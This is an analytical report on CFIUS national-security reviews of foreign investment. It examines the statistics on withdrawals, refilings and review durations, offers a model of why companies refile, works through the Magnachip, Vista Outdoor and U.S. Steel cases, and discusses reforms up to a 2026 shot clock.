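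The share of notices that went to an investigation peaked at 73 percent in 2017, when a review still lasted 30 days. It was just under half from 2019 to 2021 and has been between 55 and 57 percent since. Withdrawals during an investigation rose from 15 percent of notices in 2020 to 26 percent in 2021, though the investigation rate hardly moved. They rose again from 23 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, with no increase in investigations.

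Investigations became more likely to end in a withdrawal in those years. Companies withdrew during 27 percent of investigations in 2019, 55 percent in 2021 and 51 percent in 2025. In 2014, the earliest year in the table in CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023, companies withdrew during only 9 of 52 investigations, or 17 percent.

CFIUS warns against reading trends into these numbers, because each withdrawal depends on the facts of the deal. That warning is reasonable for changes from one year to the next. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was nine notices, which a handful of difficult deals could explain. But the facts of individual deals are a less convincing explanation for the rise since 2014, when about a sixth of investigations ended in withdrawal, compared with about half now.

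### Refilings and formal extensions

The reports for the last three years also show what companies did after they withdrew.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Withdrawals | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Refilings | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| – in the same year | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| – in the next year | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Abandoned deals | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| 15-day extensions | 1 | 2 | 8 |

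Seven of the 10 deals that companies abandoned in 2025 ended because CFIUS could find no conditions that would resolve the risk, or because the companies rejected the conditions it proposed. The other three ended for commercial reasons.

Three of the 61 withdrawals came during the review period, and CFIUS does not say whether those companies refiled. Between 48 and 51 of the 51 refilings must therefore have followed a withdrawal during an investigation. The CFIUS report is easy to misread here. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) took all 51 refilings to be part of the 58 withdrawals during an investigation, but then added the 10 abandoned deals, which brings the total to 61, not 58.

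Refilings equaled 25 percent of notices in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2023. The rate was 24 percent in 2022, with 68 refilings, according to JD Supra, and 23 percent in 2021, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department releases 2023 CFIUS annual report*. In his foreword to the report for 2023, the Treasury official in charge of investment security presented that year's drop as an improvement in efficiency and the first fall in the rate in five years. The rate then rose for two years, and in 2025 it was slightly higher than in any of the previous four.

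Part of the recent rise probably comes from the government shutdown in late 2025, as Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests. The clock stopped during the shutdown. Afterward, all the open cases resumed at once, together with filings that had been waiting, so the staff presumably had less time for each. The shutdown can't explain the whole rise, because companies withdrew an even larger share of notices in 2022, when there was no shutdown.

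Clifford Chance also links the shutdown to the rise in formal extensions, from two to eight. Kirkland & Ellis describes that rise as greater use of the flexibility in the statute. Extensions are still minor compared with refilings. Over the three years, companies refiled 136 times and CFIUS granted 11 extensions. Eight extensions of 15 days add at most 120 days in total, and two refilings can add more than that. CFIUS does not report whether companies in the extended cases later withdrew, so some deals may have had both an extension and a withdrawal.

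### How many deals the notices represent

If a company files a notice in February, withdraws it in May and refiles it that year, CFIUS counts two notices for one deal. CFIUS counted 207 notices in 2025, but 37 were refilings of notices from the same year, so the total covers 170 deals. Another 11 were refilings of notices from 2024, which leaves about 159 deals with a first notice in 2025.

The same calculation works for the two previous years. Davis Polk's figure of 15 refilings carried over from 2022 comes from that year's annual report.

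| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Refilings of the same year's notices | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| Deals with at least one notice | 198 | 178 | 170 |
| Refilings of the previous year's notices | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Deals with their first notice that year | 183 | 170 | 159 |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of new deals fell by 11, or about 6 percent. The number of notices fell by only two because there were more refilings.

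The method assumes that each withdrawn notice led to just one new notice, and that CFIUS included the new notice in its total. Deals with several refilings fit the method, since each refiling adds one notice and the method subtracts it. But the method misses notices that companies filed again after a rejection, and refilings that came too late for the annual report. It also assumes that CFIUS counts notices by the year of filing. That is the better reading because the figures for 2025 include cases that the funding lapses of 2026 delayed, although the report's introduction refers to reviews completed in 2025.

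The estimate is somewhat high in the one check against CFIUS's own numbers. In its report for 2023, CFIUS said that 35 notices with mitigation agreements or orders were about 21 percent of the year's "distinct" notices. Davis Polk points out that this implies about 167 deals. Subtraction gives 183, which the firm treats as an upper limit, and Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report* gives about 180. Deals that began with a declaration may explain the gap. CFIUS asked for a notice after 20 declarations in 2023, and it may have counted those deals only once, as declarations. The figure of 159 for 2025 could be too high for the same reason.

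Some law firms now correct the counts themselves. *CFIUS Trends Tactics and Transformations from the 2024 Annual Report*, on Mondaq, for example, counts "unique" notices, which exclude refilings but include notices that followed a declaration.

CFIUS has used different totals in different years to calculate the share of notices with mitigation agreements. It reported 21 percent for 2023, 9 percent for 2024 and 7 percent for 2025. The 2023 figure is a share of distinct notices, and the 2025 figure is a share of all notices. The 2024 figure, based on 16 agreements, is consistent with a share of the estimated number of deals, but not with a share of the 209 notices, which would be 8 percent. As a share of all notices, mitigation agreements fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, a smaller decline than the published percentages show.

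Counting deals rather than filings also changes the refiling rate. If no deal was refiled more than once, the 51 refilings came from 30 percent of the 170 deals. If ten deals were refiled twice and the others once, the share was 24 percent. The investigation rate is even less certain. A refiled deal may have gone through two investigations, or CFIUS may have cleared it in its second review. Depending on how often each happened, the 114 investigations involved from 77 to 114 deals, or 45 to 67 percent of the total.

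### What the reported durations measure

For notices that closed in the investigation period in 2025, CFIUS reports a median of 91 days and an average of 82.8. Both figures exclude tolled days, and the median can exceed 90 because of the rule on weekends and holidays.

A median of 91 days means that at least half of these cases ran to the deadline or past it. Since the average was 82.8 days, the faster half must have averaged no more than about 75. The median was also 91 days in 2023 and 2024, when the averages were 85.8 and 87.5. Davis Polk concluded from the 2023 figures that CFIUS clears few deals much before the deadline. That is still a fair description, even though the average fell in 2025.

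CFIUS does not state whether a withdrawn notice counts as "closing in investigation", but it probably does not. Just before it gives these averages, CFIUS lists the ways a case can end as "withdrawal, closing in review or investigation, or presidential decision", which treats withdrawal as separate from closing. The median also suggests that withdrawn notices are excluded. Companies withdrew 58 of the 114 notices under investigation, and they had to do so before the deadline. With those notices included, the median could have reached 91 days only if many companies had withdrawn on the last day.

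If this reading is right, the 2025 average covers only about 54 notices, fewer than half of the year's investigations. The average also leaves out the time a refiled deal spent on its first notice, often close to 90 days.

In the invented deal from the earlier sections, the companies withdrew their first notice on day 88, and CFIUS accepted the second one on day 92. The table gives three possible endings.

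| What happens to the second notice | Duration CFIUS would record | Days since CFIUS accepted the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS clears the deal on day 89, in the investigation | 89 days, closing in investigation | 180 |
| CFIUS clears the deal on day 45, in the review | 45 days, closing in review | 136 |
| The companies abandon the deal on day 60 | Probably none | 151 |

Including withdrawn notices would not solve the problem. In the first case, the average of 88 and 89 days would still be about half of the 180 days the companies waited. To measure the time per deal, CFIUS would also have to link the notices that belong to the same deal.

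This also makes it hard to tell whether the process is getting faster. The law firm Wiley's alert *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) concluded that CFIUS had generally cleared transactions within its historic averages despite the lapses in funding. That is true when each notice is counted separately, but the average for investigations fell by almost five days in the same year that refilings rose from 42 to 51. A second notice may well close sooner than the first because the agencies already know the deal. More refiling could therefore lower the average while companies wait longer.

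No official figure shows how much longer refiled deals take. Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2023 Annual Report Highlighting Enforcement Activity* says only that refiling took a number of deals well beyond 90 days. According to Davis Polk, successive periods also tend to run to their deadlines, which would put a typical refiled deal between the first two rows of the table, at four and a half to six months. That range is an estimate from practice.

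### The claim that 67 percent of deals clear in the first period

In the foreword to its report for 2025, CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of "all covered transactions" in the first 30 or 45 days. In its press release, *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, the U.S. Treasury gives the same percentage as a share of "distinct transactions". Only the press release's wording fits the published counts.

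CFIUS cleared 92 declarations in 2025. It opened no investigation into 93 notices, and companies withdrew three of those, so it cleared at most 90 notices in the review period. The number may be as low as 87, depending on when CFIUS rejected three other notices. Together, these make at most 182 clearances out of 347 filings, or 52 percent.

The number of deals is the total minus the 37 refilings and the 36 declarations after which CFIUS asked for a notice. That leaves 274 deals, or 263 without the 11 carried over from 2024. The 182 clearances are between 66 and 69 percent of these deals, which is consistent with the official figure if it is read as a share of deals.

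The combined figure of 67 percent is a poor measure for full notices because it averages two quite different procedures. CFIUS cleared 88 percent of the 104 declarations that did not lead to a notice. Of the 170 deals with a notice, it cleared at most 53 percent in a review period.

The 53 percent may overstate how many deals cleared within their first 45 days, because some of those clearances may have come in the review of a second notice, after the companies had already waited through a first review and investigation. The published counts do not show how many did. Among deals with a first notice in 2025, the share that cleared within their first 45 days was presumably somewhere between about 25 percent, if CFIUS cleared all 48 refiled notices in review, and 57 percent, if it cleared none of them there.

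It is also unclear whether the 67 percent figure for 2025 excludes deals that required mitigation. In a 2024 statement quoted by WorldECR (2024), Treasury described the equivalent figure for 2023, 66 percent, as a share of distinct transactions "that did not require mitigation measures". Davis Polk objected that this inflated the result, since CFIUS had cleared none of the deals with mitigation in the first 45 days. Neither statement for 2025 includes that condition. If CFIUS still excluded the deals it cleared with mitigation agreements, of which there were 15, the counts would allow a rate of 70 to 73 percent. To get 67, it would also have had to exclude roughly 8 to 16 clearances, perhaps those of refiled notices. Either method is possible, and only the more generous one counts the first 45 days of a second notice as the first period.

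Most of the rise in the rate, from 58 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2023, came from declarations. CFIUS cleared 76 percent of declarations in 2023, up from 58 percent in 2022, while the share of notices that avoided an investigation rose only from 43 to 45 percent. Linklaters' *CFIUS 2023 Annual Report to Congress* concluded that companies were getting cleared more often and more quickly, but the improvement was small for companies that filed notices.

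### Why China ranks first by notices

Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. Japan followed with 23, the United Arab Emirates with 18 and Canada with 15. When CFIUS counts each deal only once, China drops out of the top three, which are then Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

CFIUS does not publish the numbers behind this second ranking, but we can calculate a minimum number of repeats. Canada had only 15 notices, so it had at most 15 distinct deals, and the ranking implies that China had no more than Canada. At least 18 of the 33 Chinese notices must then have repeated an earlier filing. Most of those earlier filings were notices, since Chinese investors submitted just five declarations that year. If CFIUS included declarations in the ranking, the minimum is 14 repeats among 38 filings.

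The pattern was similar in 2023, when China again had 33 notices but Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had the most distinct deals. Japan ranked above the United Arab Emirates in distinct deals that year, although it had only 15 notices and the Emirates had 22. In 2024, China had the most notices of any country, with 26, but France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates had more distinct deals.

Davis Polk attributes the repeated Chinese notices to closer scrutiny of Chinese buyers, which is the obvious explanation. Refiling is therefore concentrated among those buyers. If Chinese investors account for a third or more of the repeats, the risk of refiling is much lower than the overall rate of 25 percent for a buyer from an allied country, and much higher for a Chinese buyer.

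Notices for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from 4 in 2024 to 17 in 2025. CFIUS does not report the number of distinct deals in each industry, so the increase could reflect many new deals or a few that companies refiled several times.

### The figures CFIUS would have to publish

CFIUS knows which notices belong to the same deal, because it already uses that information to rank countries. To show how long its process takes, it would need to add the following to its annual report:

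- the number of distinct deals with a notice, and how many of them companies refiled once, twice or more often
- the median and average number of days from the acceptance of a deal's first notice to the final outcome, with the slowest tenth of cases shown separately
- the same figures with tolled days included
- the day on which companies withdrew each notice, as an average and a range, and whether these notices enter the reported durations
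- the outcome of refiled notices, including how many CFIUS cleared in the second review, how many it cleared in the second investigation and how many deals the companies abandoned
- the share of first notices that CFIUS cleared within 45 days, separately from declarations

The second item is the most important, since it would replace most of the estimates above with a single number. None of the items would identify a company, although CFIUS might have to combine some categories in years with few cases. CFIUS could publish them all without new legislation, because the law already requires it to report how many withdrawals led to a new filing and allows it to add any other information that would help Congress assess how long reviews and investigations take.

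## Why agencies and companies agree to more time

An investigation that is still open near day 90 usually leads to clearance, a mitigation agreement, abandonment, a referral to the President or a refiling. Only refiling leaves the outcome undecided, which is the main reason the agencies and companies so often agree to it.

### The choice near day 90

| Outcome | For the companies | For the agencies |
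|---|---|---|
| Clearance | They can close the deal and get a safe harbor | They finish the case but give up almost all power to reopen it |
| Mitigation agreement | They can close, but under conditions that may cost money for years | They reduce the risk but have to monitor compliance |
| Abandonment | They lose the deal, and one side may owe the other a fee | The risk disappears without a presidential decision |
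| Referral to the President | They get an answer within 15 days, probably a prohibition | They lose control of the decision and have to justify the referral |
| Refiling | They keep the deal alive but pay for the delay | They gain up to 90 days but have to handle the case again |

Agencies that still have doubts about a deal are reluctant to clear it because the safe harbor is hard to undo. A mitigation agreement can settle those doubts, but only if the agencies and the companies agree on its terms in time.

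Companies have strong reasons to avoid a referral to the President. According to Linklaters' *Thoughts on CFIUS’s Review of Wise Road-Magnachip* (2021), most companies that receive a warning letter abandon the deal rather than face "an almost certain adverse Presidential decision". The President must announce the decision publicly, so a confidential process can end with a public finding that the buyer is a security risk. The President can also order a buyer that already owns the business to sell it. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce such an order in February 2026, against two Chinese companies with interests in Jupiter Systems.

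### When refiling is worth the delay

In a simple model, a company refiles if the rise in its chance of clearance, multiplied by the deal's value to it, exceeds the cost of delay:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the chance of clearance without refiling, p₁ is the chance with refiling, C is the cost of delay, and V is the company's expected gain from the deal, which is usually much less than the purchase price.

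Suppose V is $500 million and C is $30 million. These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrative. Refiling is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of clearance by more than 6 percentage points (30/500). A rise from 10 to 20 percent would be worth $50 million, which is more than C, even though the deal would still probably fail.

A termination fee changes the threshold. If the buyer owes the seller $70 million when the deal fails, the buyer has $570 million at stake and needs a rise of about 5.3 points. A seller with the same V and C has $430 million at stake, because the fee would offset part of its loss, and needs about 7 points. The buyer may therefore want to continue after the seller wants to give up.

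Under this model, some companies refile more than once because they cannot recover what they spent on the first delay. They weigh only the next $30 million against the next rise in their chances. If a company had faced the full $60 million cost of two refilings at the start, it would have needed a total rise of more than 12 points to justify it.

### What the agencies gain

Agencies may not have finished their analysis by day 90, or may still need to agree with each other. A law firm's commentary titled *CFIUS 2016-2017 Annual Report* notes that CFIUS generally acts by consensus, and that refiling can give its members time to negotiate conditions among themselves.

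Requiring consensus makes delays much more likely. Suppose each of the nine voting members has a 95 percent chance of being ready by day 90, and their delays are unrelated. All nine would be ready in only 63 percent of cases. The real effect is probably smaller, because a difficult deal tends to slow several members at once, but one member can still hold up the other eight.

A referral also takes work. As U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025) describes the statute, CFIUS must base a referral on an analysis of the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security. Members must give their views on that analysis, including any disagreement. CFIUS must also send the companies its unclassified reasons and let them respond. If the agencies are still divided, a refiling lets them postpone putting their disagreement in writing, which a referral would require.

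Delay mostly hurts the companies. If the buyer does not yet own the business, the risk that worries the agencies has not begun, so they lose little beyond staff time by waiting. They can therefore accept a refiling for a much smaller benefit than a company would need.

### Three public cases

CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions, so most refilings never become public. The three below became public because the American companies were publicly traded and had to inform their shareholders. They are not a typical sample, because in one a Chinese firm was trying to buy a chipmaker, and in the other two rival bidders campaigned against the deal.

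| | Magnachip and Wise Road | Vista Outdoor and Czechoslovak Group | U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal announced | March 2021 | October 2023 | December 2023 |
| First notice | Filed June 11, 2021 | Review began February 12, 2024 | Accepted March 26, 2024 |
| Number of notices | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Last refiling | September 2021 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| End of the CFIUS process | December 13, 2021 | June 25, 2024 | December 23, 2024 |
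| Days since the date of the first notice | 185 | 134 | 272 |
| Outcome | Abandoned | Cleared | Prohibited on January 3, 2025; later allowed on conditions |

### Magnachip and Wise Road

Magnachip made all its chips in South Korea and said it had no employees, tangible assets or IT systems in the United States. It therefore expected no CFIUS review when it agreed to a takeover by Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. CFIUS required the companies to file a notice anyway. Four days after they filed it, CFIUS barred them from closing the deal until the review was over.

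On August 27, 2021, CFIUS wrote that it had found national security risks in Magnachip's deal and no conditions that would adequately reduce them. It expected to refer the deal to the President unless new information changed its view. In a securities filing, Magnachip said the companies asked on September 10 to refile, to allow further discussion of possible conditions. CFIUS agreed three days later.

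In *Chinese PE Firm and Magnachip Ask CFIUS for More Time*, Houck (2021) thought the companies could have restarted at the investigation stage. They chose a full new cycle instead, and Houck took this as a sign that they expected long negotiations. On December 13, the last day of the second investigation, they withdrew the notice and ended the merger agreement. Magnachip (2021) announced that the buyer would pay it a $70.2 million termination fee.

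The model fits this case well. After the letter, the deal had almost no chance of clearance without refiling, so even a modest chance of a mitigation agreement could justify three more months. The fee gave the buyer another reason to try. Refiling wasn't a mistake just because the deal failed, since even a small chance of saving a valuable deal can be worth pursuing.

### Vista Outdoor and Czechoslovak Group

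Vista Outdoor agreed to sell its ammunition business to the Czech defense company Czechoslovak Group for $1.91 billion. While CFIUS reviewed the sale, the investment firm MNC Capital offered to buy all of Vista. MNC argued that its offer would face no CFIUS scrutiny, according to Axios' *CFIUS deadline looms on $1.9B Czech bid for Vista Outdoor ammo unit* (2024).

Vista announced on March 28, 2024 that the companies had refiled (American Rifleman, *Vista Re-Files Notice To Committee On Foreign Investment Over CSG Sale*, 2024). That was day 46 of the first notice. In 2024, CFIUS recorded no withdrawals during the review period, so the investigation had probably just begun. The companies gave up almost all of the investigation's 45 days, and refiling delayed the latest possible decision, before any extension, by only about six weeks.

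According to SGB Media, the companies said CFIUS needed more time for its diligence. The early date supports this, since the companies were not yet facing a final deadline. Their statement does not show whether CFIUS asked them to refile or they offered to.

CFIUS cleared the sale on June 25. If the new review began on the day it was announced, the clearance came on day 90 of the second notice. The Deal's *Cfius Clears Controversial Vista-Czech Group Transaction* (2024) described a path to clearance in which CSG would agree to keep supplying government customers. Vista said only that no national security concerns remained unresolved. If CFIUS imposed that condition, the extra weeks probably helped the two sides agree on its terms.

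The delay also gave MNC more time to compete. MNC lobbied against the sale during the review and raised its offer again the day after clearance. CSG raised its price by $90 million before CFIUS finished its review, according to Vista Outdoor's *CFIUS Clears Sale of The Kinetic Group to CSG* (2024), and by another $225 million in October 2024, according to Cravath's *Vista Outdoor's $1.125 Billion Sale of Revelyst to SVP* (2024).

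Most of that increase came after clearance, while Vista still needed its stockholders' approval, so the refiling doesn't explain all of it. But a buyer in CSG's position can end up paying a higher price because of the time spent waiting for CFIUS, and the seller's stockholders receive the difference. Delay can therefore cost the two sides of a deal quite different amounts, even when both sign the same request to refile.

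### U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.1 billion. On March 14, 2024, before CFIUS had accepted the notice, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should remain "domestically owned and operated". The United Steelworkers union opposed the deal, as did Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker that had tried to buy U.S. Steel.

The companies first refiled in late June, when the first notice was about to run out. On August 23, a month before the second deadline, they asked to refile again. CFIUS did not answer for 25 days. On August 31, while they were waiting, it sent a 17-page letter warning that Nippon Steel might reduce American steel production. The companies say the letter was the first time CFIUS had identified any risk, more than five months after accepting the first notice, and that CFIUS gave them one business day to reply.

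CFIUS approved the second refiling on September 17. Export Compliance Daily's *Nippon Steel Seeks to Extend CFIUS Review of US Steel Acquisition* cites a person familiar with the review as saying that the Committee needed more time to understand the deal's effect on national security and to talk with the companies. The refiling moved the deadline from September 23 to December 23, past the November presidential election, which may have suited both the White House and the companies.

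According to the companies, the talks then stalled. They proposed a mitigation agreement in September and revised it in October and December, but staff said they had no authority to comment on it. On December 23, CFIUS reported that it could not reach consensus and referred the case to the president. The companies believe about two-thirds of the agencies, including Defense, State and Treasury, considered the proposed conditions sufficient. President Biden prohibited the deal on January 3, 2025.

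These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the dates and the lack of consensus are hard to dispute. The agencies still disagreed after three notices, which shows that refiling gives divided agencies time to agree but cannot make them do so.

When President Trump later reversed the prohibition, the government received a "golden share", which Dechert describes as giving it consent rights over specified matters at U.S. Steel. The change of president mattered more to the deal's survival than the extra three months from refiling. President Trump could also have reversed a prohibition issued in September 2024, and the merger agreement allowed the companies until June 18, 2025 to close. However, an earlier prohibition might have led the companies to give up.

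### How secrecy and weak judicial review affect the choice

A company deciding whether to refile has to estimate its chance of clearance, which is difficult because reviews are secret. The agencies know how they treated similar deals, but the company cannot look this up. Experienced lawyers can help, but they know only their own clients' cases and may still be unable to tell whether the agencies would act on a warning of referral.

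Secrecy also helps companies. A privately owned buyer that abandons a deal before a referral may be able to keep the episode quiet and avoid trouble with later purchases. Secrecy is much less useful to a public company that has already announced its deal.

A company also can't easily turn to a court. Judges may not review the President's findings, though they can consider whether the process was fair. The main precedent involves Ralls, which President Obama ordered to divest four companies near Navy sites. Ralls claimed that the government had taken its property without due process, according to Lawfare. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that companies must be able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before a decision. CFIUS now sends "Ralls letters", such as the one Magnachip received, to meet that requirement.

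The letters give companies a chance to respond to objections, but they can come late. Magnachip received its letter two weeks before it asked to refile, and U.S. Steel received its letter 23 days before the second deadline. A company may need more time to answer the objections and negotiate new conditions, so a procedure meant to protect it can also lead it to refile.

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued in January 2025, asking the court to set aside the President's order and have CFIUS review the deal again, so even a victory would have brought another review. Bloomberg Government's *Nippon, US Steel Sue to Save Merger After Biden Blocks It* described their prospects as limited because the law gives the President such explicit authority. In June the court paused the case while the companies and the government talked, according to MLex's *DC Circuit Court grants US DOJ motion to hold Nippon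 Steel* (2025). By then the case had lasted about five months, longer than a full 90-day cycle. The court later dismissed it.

McCusker (2025) criticizes CFIUS for acting largely in secret and without strong judicial review. Silverberg (2025) questions whether presidential prohibitions should remain exempt from judicial review. Closer review by courts would strengthen companies' position in negotiations, since agencies would have to consider whether a referral could survive in court. It would do less to reduce refiling unless courts ruled quickly, because a company with financing in place and a contract about to expire may not be able to wait for a judgment.

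### Whether consent under threat is free

One view is that a company does not freely agree to more time when the alternative is a prohibition. Clifford Chance (2022) wrote that Magnachip and Wise Road "voluntarily elected to abandon the merger", but "voluntarily" is an awkward word when a presidential block was all but certain. The same doubt applies to their earlier request to refile.

The argument depends first on whether the company faced a threat of referral. Magnachip did, because CFIUS had announced that it expected to refer the case. Vista reported no such warning. CFIUS says most companies that withdrew in 2025 had already learned that their deal posed a risk, but an agency can identify a risk without threatening to refer the case. The argument therefore applies to only some refilings.

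It also assumes that consent given under pressure from a lawful power may not be free. Defenders of the process can answer that no foreign buyer has a right to clearance, and that an honest warning of referral helps a company by telling it where it stands. This answer is good when the agencies have finished their analysis and found a serious risk, but weaker when they are simply late. The law lets CFIUS refer a case because it cannot reach a decision, so the agencies' own delay may leave a company facing a probable prohibition. The deadline should protect the company from that delay, but the company gives up this protection when it refiles.

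In the model, a request to refile is poor evidence of free consent. Suppose the company with the $500 million deal thinks it has a 46 percent chance of clearance, which makes the deal worth $230 million to it. CFIUS then warns that it expects to refer the case. The company now estimates its chance at 5 percent if it lets the notice run out and 20 percent if it refiles. Letting the notice run out is worth $25 million, while refiling is worth $70 million after the cost of delay. The company therefore asks for more time to gain the extra $45 million, even though the deal is now worth $160 million less to it than before the warning.

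The company would make the same request whether the agencies' warning was accurate or exaggerated to gain time. If it was accurate, the company has only learned that its deal was worth less than it believed, but if it was exaggerated, the agencies have shifted the burden of their delay onto the company.

Companies also need to be able to challenge a warning they think is unfounded, but secrecy and limited judicial review make that hard. The *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which supported the steel companies, argued that nothing would check such decisions unless the court intervened. The Chamber represents businesses with an interest in easier reviews. Congress does oversee CFIUS, but usually too late to help a company that has to decide within days whether to refile.

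### Whether more time saves deals

The opposing view is that refiling helps companies because it often turns a likely failure into a clearance. Companies also know better than anyone else what a delay costs them, so a rule that denied them more time could harm the companies it was meant to protect.

The steel companies' lawsuit supports this view. They asked twice to refile and complained that CFIUS took almost a month to approve the second request. They would have had little reason to complain about a slow answer if refiling were only something CFIUS forced on companies. Here, the agencies put pressure on the companies by withholding more time.

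From 2023 to 2025, companies refiled 136 times and abandoned only 31 deals, and presidential prohibitions are rare. Most refiled deals were therefore probably cleared, even if some companies refiled twice.

CFIUS might have cleared some of the deals it approved after refiling by day 90 if refiling had not been available, because agencies that expect more time have less reason to finish early. Eichensehr and Hwang (2023), in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, write that expanding national security reviews have caused many deals to be renegotiated or blocked. When a company accepts new terms during a second cycle, the delay may have saved the deal or given the agencies longer to demand concessions.

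More time also helps only if both sides can use it. Vista and CSG got their clearance, perhaps with a supply condition. The steel companies say they kept improving an offer that CFIUS staff had no authority to discuss. Dechert notes that a rule change in November 2024 lets CFIUS set deadlines for companies during mitigation negotiations, but the steel companies say CFIUS was the side that failed to respond.

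Both views can be right about the same refiling, because a company may be better off with more time than with a referral but still worse off than if the agencies had finished by day 90. Refiling is easier to defend when the companies changed their offer late or took too long to answer questions than when they had done their part and the agencies were not ready. The U.S. Steel case seems closer to the second situation, at least by the companies' account. In Magnachip's case, the public documents do not show who was responsible for the late negotiations.

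## What happens when deadlines are lengthened or refiling is limited

If companies refile because 90 days are too few for some deals, a longer statutory period should reduce refilings. Congress tried this in 2018, when it added 15 days to the review. Withdrawals fell sharply the next year but had returned to their earlier level by 2022. Merger and drug regulators work under different limits, and their cases also run past them.

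### Before and after the 2018 change

The longer review took effect when the President signed the law in August 2018, so 2017 was the last full year under the old timetable and 2019 the first under the new one. Between those years, investigations fell from 73 to 49 percent of notices, and withdrawals during an investigation fell from 30 to 13 percent. The number of notices hardly changed, so a lighter caseload does not explain the drop. But by 2022, under the same law, withdrawals had returned to 30 percent.

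The result also depends heavily on the starting year. In 2016, when the review lasted 30 days, 46 percent of notices went to an investigation, and companies withdrew 12 percent of all notices during that stage. Someone comparing 2016 with 2019 would conclude that the extra 15 days had not helped.

A second problem is that Chinese buyers, whose deals CFIUS examines most closely, filed far less often. They filed 60 notices in 2017 and 25 in 2019, according to the Committee's earlier reports. Suppose CFIUS had investigated all 35 of the missing notices and the companies had withdrawn every one. Without them, 2017 would have had 202 notices, with 137 investigations (68 percent) and 35 withdrawals (17 percent). On that extreme assumption, the loss of Chinese filings would explain about three quarters of the fall in withdrawals but only about a fifth of the fall in investigations.

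Declarations distort the comparison in the other direction, because they took easy deals out of the notice count and so raised the share of the remaining notices that ran into trouble. CFIUS cleared only 2 declarations in 2018, when few kinds of deal were eligible, but 35 in 2019 and 120 in 2021. The table below counts each cleared declaration as a notice that cleared in the review period.

| Year | Declarations cleared | Investigations, adjusted share | Withdrawals during investigation, adjusted share |
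|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | 46% | 12% |
| 2017 | None | 73% | 30% |
| 2019 | 35 | 42% | 11% |
| 2021 | 120 | 33% | 18% |
| 2022 | 90 | 43% | 23% |
| 2025 | 92 | 38% | 19% |

The adjustment is probably too large, because the 2018 law also brought in deals that nobody would have filed before. The true rates should lie between the adjusted and published ones. Either way, withdrawals roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, so declarations account for only part of the rebound.

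The refiling rate changed most sharply between 2020 and 2021, although the statutory periods were the same in both years. According to Wilson Sonsini, companies refiled 21 of 187 notices (11 percent) in 2020 and more than 20 percent in 2021, though the firm cautions that several deals went through repeated cycles, which inflates the count. The length of the statutory periods can't explain the increase. Workload and the mix of cases are more likely explanations, since the number of notices rose by 45 percent in 2021 and notices from Chinese investors rose from 17 to 44.

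The longer review probably did let CFIUS clear more deals without an investigation, since the investigation rate has never returned to the levels of 2017 and 2018. But part of that gain is only a change of label. A deal cleared on day 40 counted as an investigation under the old law and counts as a review under the new one, though the buyer waits 40 days either way.

The evidence that the change reduced refiling for long is much weaker. Companies withdrew during 41 percent of investigations in 2017, 27 percent in 2019 and 53 percent in 2022. A longer review should raise that percentage somewhat, because the easier cases now finish before an investigation starts. But the number of withdrawals was also higher in 2022 than in 2017 (87 against 70), even though the agencies had 15 more days for each case. We can't tell from these figures whether companies would have withdrawn even more often under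 the old timetable.

### A deadline for the companies' answers

CFIUS has also tried to reduce refiling by making companies respond faster. In 2024 it proposed giving them three business days to respond to its mitigation terms, unless it allowed longer. The regulations had previously set no deadline for these responses. According to an article in the National Law Review, CFIUS argued that slow replies could keep it from finishing an investigation within 45 days, forcing companies to withdraw and refile. The article objected that companies need time to study mitigation agreements, which are often complex and can be expensive to comply with.

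The final rule is milder. It lets CFIUS set a deadline of at least three business days but does not require one in every case, according to Dechert. The rule took effect on December 26, 2024, and refilings rose in 2025, its first full year. Because of the government shutdown, the increase does not show that the rule failed.

The new deadline for companies could have addressed only half of the problem, since the agencies have no matching deadline for answering a company's proposal. There were also fewer agreements to negotiate in 2025. Covington cites Justice Department figures showing that the department required mitigation in only 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years. If slow companies were the main cause of refiling, these two changes should have reduced it at least somewhat.

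### The shot clock of 2026

The latest attempt targets the agencies themselves. Mitchell and Dumbacher wrote in May 2026 that CFIUS had recently publicly announced its internal shot clock, officially named Project Shot Clock. Debevoise cautions that companies cannot enforce it. No public rule sets out how many days a case may wait before it moves up to more senior officials, who those officials are, or what happens if they are late too.

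The goals behind it are clearer than the procedure. In an April 2026 speech, *Assistant Secretary Chris Pilkerton's Remarks at ACI CFIUS Conference*, Pilkerton listed efficiency, predictability and better "customer service" among the aims of the Treasury office that runs CFIUS. The prepared text does not mention a shot clock. A few weeks earlier, Covington had noticed more emphasis on settling harmless cases within the statutory periods and on identifying the need for mitigation earlier, so that the two sides could sign an agreement before the deadline.

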